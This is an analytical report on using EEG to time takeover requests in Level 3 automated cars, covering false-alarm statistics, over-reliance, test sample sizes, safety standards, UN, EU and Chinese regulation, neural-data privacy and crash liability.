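Existing standards cover only part of the problem. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice*, from the British standards body BSI, concludes that current standards do not cover the variety of real situations. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, also treats it as an open question what a car should do after detecting an impaired driver. The options it considers include slowing down, stopping in the lane and stopping on the shoulder.

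If EEG detected sleepiness well before a planned handover, the car would have time to move to the slow lane and find a hard shoulder. A false alarm at that stage would delay the trip by a few minutes, but one that stopped the car in a live lane could kill someone.

### How often the alarm would be wrong

Sleep at the wheel is rarer than fatigue, so false alarms can outnumber true ones by even more than in the earlier fatigue example. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver is asleep in 1 minute out of 200. The detector judges each minute separately, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The chance that an alarm is true is

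$$P(\text{asleep} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.005}{0.90 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 0.995} \approx 0.083$$

The driver gets about three false alarms an hour and one true alarm every 3.7 hours, so about 8% of alarms are true. Reducing false alarms to one every ten hours would require a specificity of about 99.8%.

Waiting for three alarms in a row would not prevent false alarms for a driver who chews gum or naturally produces a lot of alpha activity, because that driver will trigger the detector minute after minute. If errors in successive minutes were independent, waiting would reduce false alarms to less than one in 100 hours. It also leaves a sleeping driver undetected for at least three minutes, in which the car travels 5 kilometres.

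The share of alarms that are true may be even lower on the road than in the laboratory. Peng and colleagues cite researchers who found that people tend to be sleepier in a simulator than in a real car. If a detector has an acceptable share of true alarms with sleepy drivers in a simulator, that share would be smaller with drivers who are seldom asleep.

The same arithmetic applies to detecting drunk drivers. Even 99.9% accuracy could produce millions to tens of millions of wrong decisions a year in the United States, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress that Carscoops quotes. NHTSA's earlier notice, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), also lists the difficulty of distinguishing between impairment states such as drowsiness and distraction. EEG has the same difficulty because theta rises with both effort and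 drowsiness.

Drivers start ignoring alarms that are usually wrong. *Towards the Adaptation of Warning Driver Assistance* (Reinmüller, 2019) cites a field test in which nearly a third of drivers would have switched off a collision warning if they could, because it annoyed them. Drivers who find an EEG system annoying can switch it off at any time by taking off the headset.

Even an alarm that drivers notice may not change what they decide to do. Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *In-vehicle Drowsy Driving Detection and Alerting*, had 72 men drive a simulator manually from 2 to 6 a.m. The men could stop to rest but earned more for arriving early. A third had no warnings, a third had a lane departure warning, and a third had that warning plus a drowsiness alert. Drivers with both left their lane less often than those with neither, and their eyes were closed for less of the time before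 each departure. But they did not take more breaks. A drowsiness alert before a handover might therefore rouse tired drivers for the takeover without persuading them to rest before driving on.

### Drivers who rely on the monitor

Monitoring can also change the behaviour it measures. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation, who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car inferred from forces on the steering wheel whether the driver was holding it. If not, the car issued increasingly urgent reminders, then slowed down and locked the driver out of the automated steering for the rest of the trip.

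The recordings contained 3,858 reminders and 16 lockouts. As the month went on, drivers answered reminders faster and let fewer of them escalate. But they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and triggered more first-stage reminders. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a summary by IIHS, the insurers' institute that led the study, adds that drivers took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each alert. They seem to have learned how much inattention the system allowed. But all 14 drivers had the same reminders, so growing trust in the automation may explain part of the change.

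*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla owners have fooled the cabin camera that monitors drivers by using sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. One owner said he slept while the system drove. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* also found over-reliance and complacency to be common in interviews with 60 Australian drivers.

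All this evidence comes from systems that leave the driver responsible for watching the road. At Level 3, drivers may look away, so over-reliance would take another form. A driver might doze, or become more absorbed in a film, believing that the car will notice and allow extra time.

Three experiments by Reinmüller come closest to testing this, because the warnings adapted to the driver's distraction. In the first, 46 people on a test track responded to warnings, sometimes while talking to a passenger. During conversations the system normally added a vibration to the warning sound, but in 20% of cases it gave the wrong kind of warning. When the expected vibration did not come, drivers who knew the rule were delayed by more than the conversation and the weaker warning could explain, while drivers who did not know it had no extra delay.

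The next experiment put 48 people in a simulator, where the car ahead sometimes braked. An adaptive system gave attentive drivers a visual warning and added a vibration or a jerk of the brakes for distracted drivers. It was again wrong 20% of the time. When it mistakenly gave distracted drivers only the visual warning, they reacted more slowly and had more near-crashes than with a simple system that always gave only that warning. Correct warnings made up for the effect of distraction. But even when the adaptive system's warnings were correct, drivers were no safer overall than with the simple system.

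In the last experiment, the 48 participants were told that the system would warn them earlier when they were distracted. They followed the car ahead more closely when they had this system, although no emergency occurred in the main part of the drive. Those who could see on a display whether the system classified them as distracted spent more time on their other task.

These results mean that a false "ready" from the EEG may become more dangerous once drivers expect the car to protect them. Reinmüller concludes that drivers are less likely to adapt in this way if they don't notice that the system is adaptive. With an EEG headset they will almost certainly notice, because they have to put it on and will want to know why.

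In the illustrative population, a little reliance on the monitor would cancel its benefit. Giving drivers labelled not ready 16 seconds to take over reduced late takeovers from 0.42% to 0.10%. But if disengaged drivers relied on the monitor and their median takeover time rose from 4.0 to 5.3 seconds, the rate would return to about 0.42%.

### How many takeovers a safety claim needs

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that fewer than 1 takeover in 1,000 fails. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent takeovers would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

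$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

The test therefore requires about 3,000 takeovers with no failures. The largest set of takeovers with EEG described so far, Huang and Zhang's, contains 513, about a sixth of that number. Raters scored 108 of the 513 as poor.

If one takeover fails, the test needs about 4,700 takeovers. A system twice as safe as required, with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 takeovers without a failure. Developers should therefore plan for a larger test from the start, because adding takeovers until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

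Takeovers by the same person are not independent. If each driver takes over eight times and the results within a driver have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of takeovers grows by a factor of about 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, from 3,000 to roughly 5,100, from about 640 drivers. The safety claim would also hold only for the mix of hazards, time budgets and drivers in the test. If 20% of drivers are disengaged, only 600 of 3,000 takeovers are by the people the system is supposed to protect.

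Showing that EEG makes takeovers safer requires a comparison with cars that do not use it. In the illustrative population, a study would need about 4,000 takeovers in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant drop in late takeovers if the true rate fell from 0.42% to 0.10%. The longer fixed time budget of 12.7 seconds achieved the same 0.10% without EEG, so the comparison group should have that budget. The expected difference in safety would then be close to zero.

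Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 handovers may be too high. If 100,000 cars each hand over once a day, that rate means 100 failures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on in how many of those cases the car can brake to a harmless stop by itself.

### What the safety standards ask for

Two international standards cover different parts of the problem. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. Engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the people involved could still control it. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. At level D, the strictest, random hardware faults should lead to the hazard less than once in 100 million hours of operation.

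For an EEG sensor, such malfunctions include a broken amplifier, a frozen output and a software fault that swaps two channels. Engineers know how to deal with these by measuring electrode impedance, feeding in a known test signal, checking that the values keep changing, and switching to the standard time budget when a check fails.

But a sensor can also be wrong when nothing is broken. The detector in the alarm example misses 10% of sleeping minutes, or about 0.03 minutes an hour. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, where a function works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, as well as foreseeable misuse. Developers who follow it find the conditions that trigger errors, test the known ones, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A triggering condition might be low sun for a camera, while the list for EEG would include chewing gum, a rough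 road that shakes the electrodes at 12 Hz, coffee before the baseline recording, and a headset worn too far back.

A statistical estimate of a driver's readiness is hard to test for safety because testers cannot check it directly. They can test a camera by placing a dummy pedestrian 50 metres in front of the car, but they cannot put a driver into a known state of readiness. They can only issue a takeover request and observe the response, which tests the estimate at one moment and makes the driver more alert. They cannot tell whether an estimate of "ready" was correct when no request was issued.

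Redundancy, the usual remedy for an unreliable sensor, doesn't help much either if the second sensor is another EEG headset, because both would record the same ambiguous theta and produce the same error. The second sensor has to be of another kind, such as a camera. Rating controllability is also circular here, because it requires assuming how well drivers can take over, which the EEG is supposed to measure.

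The practical solution is to let the EEG only add warning time, as in the rule for lengthening the time budget. Braking and the minimal-risk manoeuvre can then meet the strict requirements without it, and a failed sensor would leave the driver with an ordinary Level 3 car. This holds only if drivers behave as they would in such a car, so the safety case should include evidence about over-reliance.

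### Who is missing from the samples

Most of the people in these experiments were young and healthy. The average age was under 30 in Huang and Zhang's experiment, the parked-car test and *When Context Dominates*. Gaspar and colleagues tested only men between 21 and 30, and 12 of the 14 drivers Mueller and colleagues observed were men.

The alpha rhythm tends to slow with age. In some people with dementia it falls below 8 Hz, where standard software counts it as theta. The theta/alpha ratio would then always be high, and the car might class an alert person as overloaded or drowsy. Comparing each driver with their own baseline would correct only part of this error.

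Medication can cause the opposite and more dangerous mistake, a false "ready". Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety and sleep problems, typically increase beta power while making people drowsier. The engagement index would therefore rise as the driver became less fit to take over.

Experiments commonly exclude people with neurological conditions, and small samples would miss many of these conditions anyway. A random sample of 69 drivers has a 50% chance of including nobody with a condition that affects 1 person in 100.

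Hair and headwear can also exclude people, because thick, tightly curled or braided hair, wigs, headscarves and turbans can keep electrodes away from the scalp. Researchers usually leave unusable recordings out of the analysis, so the published accuracy applies only to people for whom the sensor worked. A fair report would also state how many people tried the headset, how many got a usable signal, and what kind of hair or headwear the others had.

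An average can hide a group for whom the system hardly works. Suppose the false alarm rate is 2% per minute for nine tenths of drivers and 32% for the rest. The average is 5%, as in the alarm example, but the smaller group would get about 19 false alarms an hour. Developers therefore need separate results for each group, and to claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, they need about 3,000 failure-free takeovers per group.

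### From recorded data to live use

A test programme can start where nobody is at risk and give the system more influence only after it has met a target fixed in advance. One possible sequence is:

1. **Recorded data.** Developers freeze the software and run a driver-held-out test on recorded drives. They also add faults on purpose, such as a loose electrode, a frozen channel or ten minutes of chewing. The system passes if it reports "no signal" when it should and beats a model that has only a camera.
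2. **Simulator.** The EEG now changes the time budgets, with yoked drivers for comparison. The sample includes older people, sleepy people and people on common medication. Some requests come after an hour or more of uneventful driving, so that participants stop expecting them.
3. **Test track.** A trained safety driver with a second set of controls sits beside the participant. This stage adds vibration, sunlight and real braking, and shows whether the minimal-risk manoeuvre works when the participant does not respond.
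4. **Silent running.** Ordinary drivers wear the sensor in their own Level 3 cars. The system records what it would have done but changes nothing.
5. **Limited live use.** The system may give an extra early alert before planned handovers, and nothing else. Some drivers, chosen at random, have the same car without the EEG function.

Silent running is the cheapest way to learn the real rates of false alarms and signal loss. With 200 cars each making one handover a day, a trial would record 3,000 handovers in 15 days. Most would be routine handovers to attentive drivers, so the trial would have to run much longer to include enough sleepy ones. The car's ordinary driver monitoring must stay on throughout, because researchers cannot let a driver sleep through a handover request to test whether the EEG detects sleep.

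Silent running cannot reveal over-reliance, because drivers get no help to rely on. Detecting it requires live use that lasts long enough for habits to form. Mueller and colleagues saw behaviour change over a month. Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues compared control and test groups in a field trial of a drowsiness warning for lorries, with 102 drivers from three haulage fleets (*Assessment of a drowsy driver warning system for heavy-vehicle drivers*). A trial of that size could detect a large change in how often drivers doze or ignore alerts, but would be far too small to show a difference in crashes.

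Before the live trial starts, the developers should also write down which results would end it. One such result would be that drivers with the EEG function fall asleep more often than those without it, even if all of them have so far woken up in time.

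## Deciding whether EEG belongs in a production car

A manufacturer that can show an EEG system is safe still has to decide whether it is worth fitting. The car will probably have a camera that monitors the driver anyway, without the driver having to wear anything. EEG therefore has to improve on the camera by enough to justify a headset that becomes uncomfortable within two hours, a recording of the driver's brain activity, and a new source of dispute after a crash.

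### What cars can predict without EEG

Deo and Trivedi averaged their raters' scores into an Observable Readiness Index and trained a neural network to predict it from sensors that the driver does not touch. Four cameras recorded the face, hands, posture and feet. Other sensors measured how far the hands were from the controls and the feet from the pedals. The network predicted the index from the last two seconds of data, with an average error of 0.449 on the five-point scale. Three of the six drivers in the test data were not in the training data.

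The network's average error was 0.57 with hand data alone, 0.58 with gaze data alone and 1.00 with foot data alone. Combining gaze and hand data reduced the error to 0.46, so nearly all of the network's accuracy came from two kinds of camera data. However, the network predicted the raters' opinions, so its error does not show how well it would predict a takeover.

*Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (Kazemi, Rezaei and Azarmi, 2024) reports a smaller error, 0.363, from a single camera pointed at the face. The data were 15 clips of about 12 seconds, in which people looked at set places inside a car as instructed. Two raters scored readiness from head position and gaze, so the network's task was mainly to estimate where each person was looking.

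Deo and Trivedi call EEG the most faithful representation of a driver's brain activity but consider it too intrusive for commercial vehicles. Kazemi and colleagues also consider physiological sensors in general too intrusive, but they cite Deo and Trivedi for this, and neither group tested EEG.

*DeepTake* predicts what drivers do after a takeover request, which is a better target than raters' opinions. Its neural network uses data from the 10 seconds before the request. The inputs come from eye-tracking glasses, a pulse and skin-conductance sensor, the car and a questionnaire, and include the task the driver is doing. The network was 96% accurate at predicting whether drivers would take over. With three classes each, it was 93% accurate at predicting how soon they would do so and 83% at predicting how well. When the researchers divided takeover time into five classes, accuracy fell to 77%.

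These figures come from 17 people aged 18 to 30, who used a gaming steering wheel and a 30-inch monitor. In about an hour, each had 18 real requests, 18 false alarms and 9 hazards with no request. With an event about every 80 seconds, they had little chance to become deeply absorbed or sleepy. The researchers also told participants that they were responsible for the car throughout, as they would be at Level 2.

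The test is hard to assess because the paper describes both a random split into training, validation and test data and cross-validation that kept each participant's data in one group. It is unclear which procedure produced the main results. Each event supplied 2,560 samples, so a random split could have put samples from the same event in both the training and test data. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, was only 47% accurate on takeover time with the same data. The network may have found complicated patterns that logistic regression missed, or it may have recognised individual events, which flexible classifiers do more easily.

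Other systems without EEG are less accurate but were tested on more people. According to Kazemi and colleagues, Braunagel and colleagues classified drivers' readiness as high or low with 79% accuracy in a simulator study with 81 participants, using gaze, the driver's task and the complexity of the traffic.

Eye tracking can also estimate mental workload, which researchers hope to measure with EEG. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From prediction to prevention*, a simulator study of 44 people on urban expressway ramps. Higher workload lengthened takeover time, most of all in scenes that looked safe but were mentally demanding. Their model also anticipated risky events, such as a vehicle cutting in, at most 0.78 seconds ahead. A car at 100 km/h travels 22 metres in that time, so the prediction could improve a warning but not add much to the driver's time budget.

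Van Miltenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found no relation between EEG band power and reaction time. The two experiments differ too much to prove that eye tracking is better, but they give a manufacturer no reason to assume that EEG is better.

### A direct test of what EEG adds

None of the EEG takeover experiments described so far compares predictions made with and without EEG for the same drivers. Huang and Zhang's 84% from EEG and *DeepTake*'s 83% without it come from separate experiments, so they don't show whether adding EEG improves predictions.

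Even if both figures came from the same takeovers, they would not show how much combining the two models would help. If the models failed on the same drivers, combining them would gain almost nothing. A good combination could be far more accurate than either model if they failed on different drivers, because at least one would then be right about every takeover.

The experiment would not have to be very large. Let b be the share of takeovers that only the model with EEG predicts correctly, and c the share that only the model without EEG does. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent takeovers needed is about

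$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

Suppose EEG raises accuracy from 75% to 80% by correcting 10% of all predictions and making another 5% wrong. The formula then gives a required sample of about 470 takeovers. If each driver takes over eight times, and results from the same driver have a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises to about 800 takeovers. That means 100 drivers, compared with the 69 from whom Huang and Zhang obtained usable data.

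Both models should take the driver's task and the traffic as inputs, and the EEG should add a few measures chosen in advance. Adding hundreds of features to a small data set can lower accuracy on new drivers, which would make EEG look useless even if one or two of the features were informative.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

EEG has most to offer when a driver looks attentive but is not. Two drivers might both watch the motorway with their hands in their laps while the car drives, one following the traffic and the other rehearsing an argument with her landlord. A camera would record the same posture and gaze for both. Camera-based systems check whether gaze, head posture and hands are consistent with active driving, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The distracted driver would pass these checks, as well as those in Audi's version, which analyses head position, head movement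 and blinking.

Cameras may still detect part of this. Drivers who are deep in thought tend to stare straight ahead and check their mirrors less, and mental effort widens the pupils. The workload estimate by Shao and colleagues depends on this link between the eyes and mental effort. But pupils react far more strongly to light than to mental effort, so a measure that works in a dim simulator may fail when the car leaves a tunnel, and sunglasses can hide the eyes.

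EEG would not necessarily do better. Alpha power can rise with both drowsiness and concentration, and Yang and colleagues' hazard detector had a balanced accuracy of only 65% on new people. None of the experiments described so far shows that EEG can identify drivers who watch the road while thinking about something else and then take over badly. Researchers could test this by stopping the simulation at some random moments to ask drivers what they were thinking about, and issuing takeover requests at others.

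The argument for EEG is also weaker at Level 3 than at Level 2, because many Level 3 drivers will be looking at a screen, and the camera can detect that. To add useful information, EEG would have to measure how absorbed they are.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules on driver monitoring mentions or prohibits EEG, and a manufacturer can probably meet all of them with cameras and ordinary controls.

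| Rule | What the car must do | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, in force | Check that a Level 3 driver is available | Examples include eyes, head and controls |
| UN Regulation 185, adopted June 2026 | Check readiness before handing over | The draft mentions gaze |
| EU distraction warning, all new cars since July 2026 | Warn a distracted driver | Cameras in practice |
| China's GB 44721-2026, from July 2027 | Monitor a Level 3 driver's ability to take over | None named in the press report |

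Regulation 157 has the most detailed requirements. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate criteria have each shown that the driver is available within the last 30 seconds. UNECE's examples are use of controls that only the driver operates, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movements of the head or body. The list is open, so a manufacturer could propose EEG with documented evidence to justify it.

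If fewer than two criteria are working, the car must warn the driver at once and issue a takeover request if the warning lasts 15 seconds. A car that relied on EEG and one other criterion would start this sequence whenever the headset came off. The car must also start it if it officially classes the driver as unavailable because of an EEG reading. Manufacturers should therefore have two criteria that work without EEG and keep the EEG reading out of the official decision.

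The regulation also requires the car to issue the request as soon as it detects an unplanned event, so the car cannot use EEG to delay the request until the driver seems more ready.

Drivers can take over by gripping the wheel in response to the takeover request. The car may then switch off the automation only after confirming that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Manufacturers may use other criteria that are equally safe, but EEG is a poor candidate because the driver is moving at that moment and the recording is at its noisiest.

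These provisions come from the version in force since January 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a 2025 supplement covers engine starts and lane changes but does not change the provisions on driver availability. A larger change came in June 2026, when the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These rules include Regulation 185, and a proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under it from Regulation 157.

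The new rules require the car to verify that the user is ready before it hands over control, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that the draft refers to gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore use an unusual sensor such as EEG, but would have to prove that it works.

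In October 2026, four countries and the road safety group ETSC proposed an addition, listed on GlobalAutoRegs. It would require the car to abandon the handover and bring itself to a safe state if the user is not suitably engaged when the handover time runs out. That would make it more important to measure engagement after the request, which again favours cameras over EEG.

The EU's distraction rule matters most for the cost comparison. Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that all new cars sold in the EU must now warn distracted drivers, which makes in-cabin cameras and sensors a critical requirement. The rule comes from the General Safety Regulation (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, 2019), which defines the warning system by its purpose rather than by its sensor. A manufacturer that has already paid for a driver-facing camera can add a readiness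 estimate largely in software, whereas EEG needs new hardware.

A UN regulation on drowsiness warnings, based on an EU rule, passed by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026). This rule also gives manufacturers a reason to develop a product that would compete with EEG in detecting sleepiness, the state for which EEG has the best prospects.

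China's standard becomes mandatory on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and requires Level 3 systems to monitor the driver's ability to take over, according to Beijing Business Today's *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (2026). "Ability to take over" is closer to readiness than Regulation 157's "availability", because a driver who blinks normally may still be too absorbed to respond well. If testers interpret the phrase strictly, manufacturers may need better measures than eye closure and head movement.

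Whether EEG belongs in a production car may matter less if US regulators stop requiring steering wheels, because a car without one has no handover to time. Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, reports that the head of NHTSA has questioned whether driverless cars need manual controls at all.

### What a brain recording could reveal

An EEG system for takeovers needs only one estimate, but the recording contains other information about the driver. It partly identifies them and may show signs of epilepsy, dementia or sedative medication. A car with a screen could also display names or pictures and look for the stronger brain response people tend to have to things they recognise. This would be difficult with a few noisy electrodes in a moving car, and EEG cannot read out a driver's thoughts. However, a stored recording could be analysed with better software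 ten years later.

Laws on such data are recent and differ widely. California has treated neural data as sensitive since January 2025. Montana extended its genetic privacy law to data from neurotechnology in October 2025, and in July 2026 Connecticut added neural data to the sensitive data that companies need consent to process. California's definition excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so a sleepiness estimate from EEG could fall under the law, while the same estimate from a camera would not count as neural data. This gives manufacturers another reason to prefer the camera.

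The EU has no separate law on brain data. Its General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to health data, which may include an EEG recording that reveals a neurological condition or even drowsiness. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They called for explicit consent and transparency, and warned against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity.

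Processing the signal in the car and deleting it within seconds would remove the largest risks, because no recording would remain for a thief, an insurer or a later owner to search. The General Safety Regulation already takes this approach for drowsiness and distraction warning systems, which must work in a closed loop, delete their data immediately after processing and keep it from third parties. An EEG system that only times takeover requests might fall outside that provision, but a manufacturer could follow it anyway.

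Deletion leaves some problems unsolved. The system still has to keep each driver's baseline, although that can be a few numbers stored on the headset. The car's behaviour also reveals the reading, since passengers who hear an early alert learn that the driver seemed sleepy. And developers need recordings to find out why the system failed. They could collect these from trial volunteers, as long as they do not also enrol customers through a box ticked when buying the car.

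### Drivers who cannot easily refuse

A private buyer can choose not to wear the headset, but a lorry driver whose employer requires it may lose work by refusing. European data protection authorities hold that this kind of pressure means employees can rarely consent freely to monitoring. An employer would therefore usually need another legal basis and would have to show that a less intrusive method is not enough, which would be hard when the cab already has a camera that can monitor the driver.

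Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble does not count fatigue as an emotion, so a system that detects sleepiness would be allowed, but an employer could not check the same recording for boredom or frustration as part of a performance review. Connecticut's privacy law does not cover people acting as employees, so a driver there could have more protection in a private car than at work.

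Consent also has to cover unexpected findings. If the software flags slow alpha rhythms in a 58-year-old driver, an employer who sees the result might take away his routes before a doctor has examined him. It is safest if only the driver receives the alerts and the employer learns only whether the equipment works. Employers may object to paying for information they cannot see, but a driver who expects to be punished for sleepiness has a strong reason to loosen an electrode.

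### Who takes the blame after a crash

The data recorder that Regulation 157 requires does not log the driver's state. The UK government's consultation *Safe use of Automated Lane Keeping System* lists what the recorder does log, including when the automation was switched on and off, each takeover request with its cause, emergency manoeuvres, minimal-risk manoeuvres and severe failures. The government's summary of responses, *Safe use of automated lane keeping system ALKS*, reports that a network of crash investigators suggested adding the driver's attentiveness and availability. Other respondents warned that recorder data could be personal data and that its ownership was unclear.

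Suppose a car's EEG system logs the driver as "ready" and the car issues a takeover request, but the driver responds after 11 seconds, too late to prevent a crash. The manufacturer could argue that the driver was fit to take over and negligently failed to do so, and the driver would have no record with which to dispute the log.

In such a case, the reading is probably wrong. In the made-up population used to compare time budgets, the detector is right 80% of the time, and 640 of the 680 drivers labelled ready are attentive. But attentive drivers almost never take longer than 10 seconds, so among drivers labelled ready who do,

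$$P(\text{disengaged} \mid \text{"ready"},\ T > 10\text{ s}) = \frac{40 \times 0.021}{40 \times 0.021 + 640 \times 0.00004} \approx 0.97$$

A court would be badly wrong to take "80% accurate" to mean an 80% chance that the driver in the case before it was ready. The chance is much lower, because cases reach court after a driver responds late, and in most of those cases the detector had wrongly judged the driver ready.

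The log can also count against the manufacturer. If it shows "not ready" and the car used the standard time budget, the driver's lawyer will ask why the car did not act on the sensor reading. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. A false "ready" in the log could then help prove that the car was defective.

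The level of automation affects who is responsible. At Level 2, the driver is always responsible, according to the text of Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that under German law, a Level 3 driver may read emails but must remain able to take over on noticing errors in the system. The motoring federation FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. A "ready" EEG reading taken before the takeover request describes a period when the system was driving, so it should not be used as evidence that the driver had already accepted responsibility.

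If a manufacturer has to log the reading, it should record the estimated probability, the signal quality, the software version and what the car did in response. The label "No sign of sleepiness detected" would also be more accurate than "ready", which suggests that the driver knew about the vehicle ahead.

### Private cars, fleets and laboratories

The case for EEG is weakest in private cars. Few Level 3 cars are on sale in Europe, and the owner would have to put on a headset before every trip to get a slightly better-timed warning. A longer fixed time budget gives everyone much the same protection. An earpiece is more plausible, since some people might accept one that also plays music and warns them when they are getting sleepy. Its failures would do limited harm if it were an optional extra that could only add an early alert.

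Professional fleets offer better conditions for EEG than private cars. Regulation 157 has covered goods vehicles since June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and lorry drivers spend long, monotonous hours on motorways, where most handovers can be planned. The same people drive every day, so a depot could fit the sensor, check the contacts and keep a baseline for each driver. A fleet could reasonably run a voluntary trial of sleepiness alerts before planned handovers, with a camera-only group for comparison. It should also test whether shorter shifts or an extra break would help more, because drowsiness alerts did not persuade drivers to stop and rest in Gaspar and colleagues' experiment.

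EEG is most promising in the laboratory, as a reference for building camera systems. Researchers would record volunteers with a gel cap and a cabin camera at the same time. Specialists would mark in the EEG when each person fell asleep, and a camera model would learn to recognise those moments from eyelids, head and posture. The manufacturer would test the model on held-out drivers, then sell only the camera. In the laboratory, volunteers can consent freely, technicians can clean the signal afterwards, and nobody's safety depends on the electrodes.

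This works only as well as the EEG labels. They are good for sleep, which specialists routinely identify from EEG, and the study of drivers woken by takeover requests used EEG to verify that they had been asleep. They are much less reliable for workload. If the EEG correctly classifies a driver as overloaded or not 80% of the time, and the camera model reproduces 90% of those labels with independent errors, the camera is right only

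$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$$

of the time. For workload and readiness, developers should train the camera on how drivers actually took over and use the EEG to investigate its mistakes. If EEG recorded before the request turns out to identify many of the drivers whom the camera wrongly passed as ready, and does so in new drivers too, manufacturers would have their first direct reason to put it in a car.
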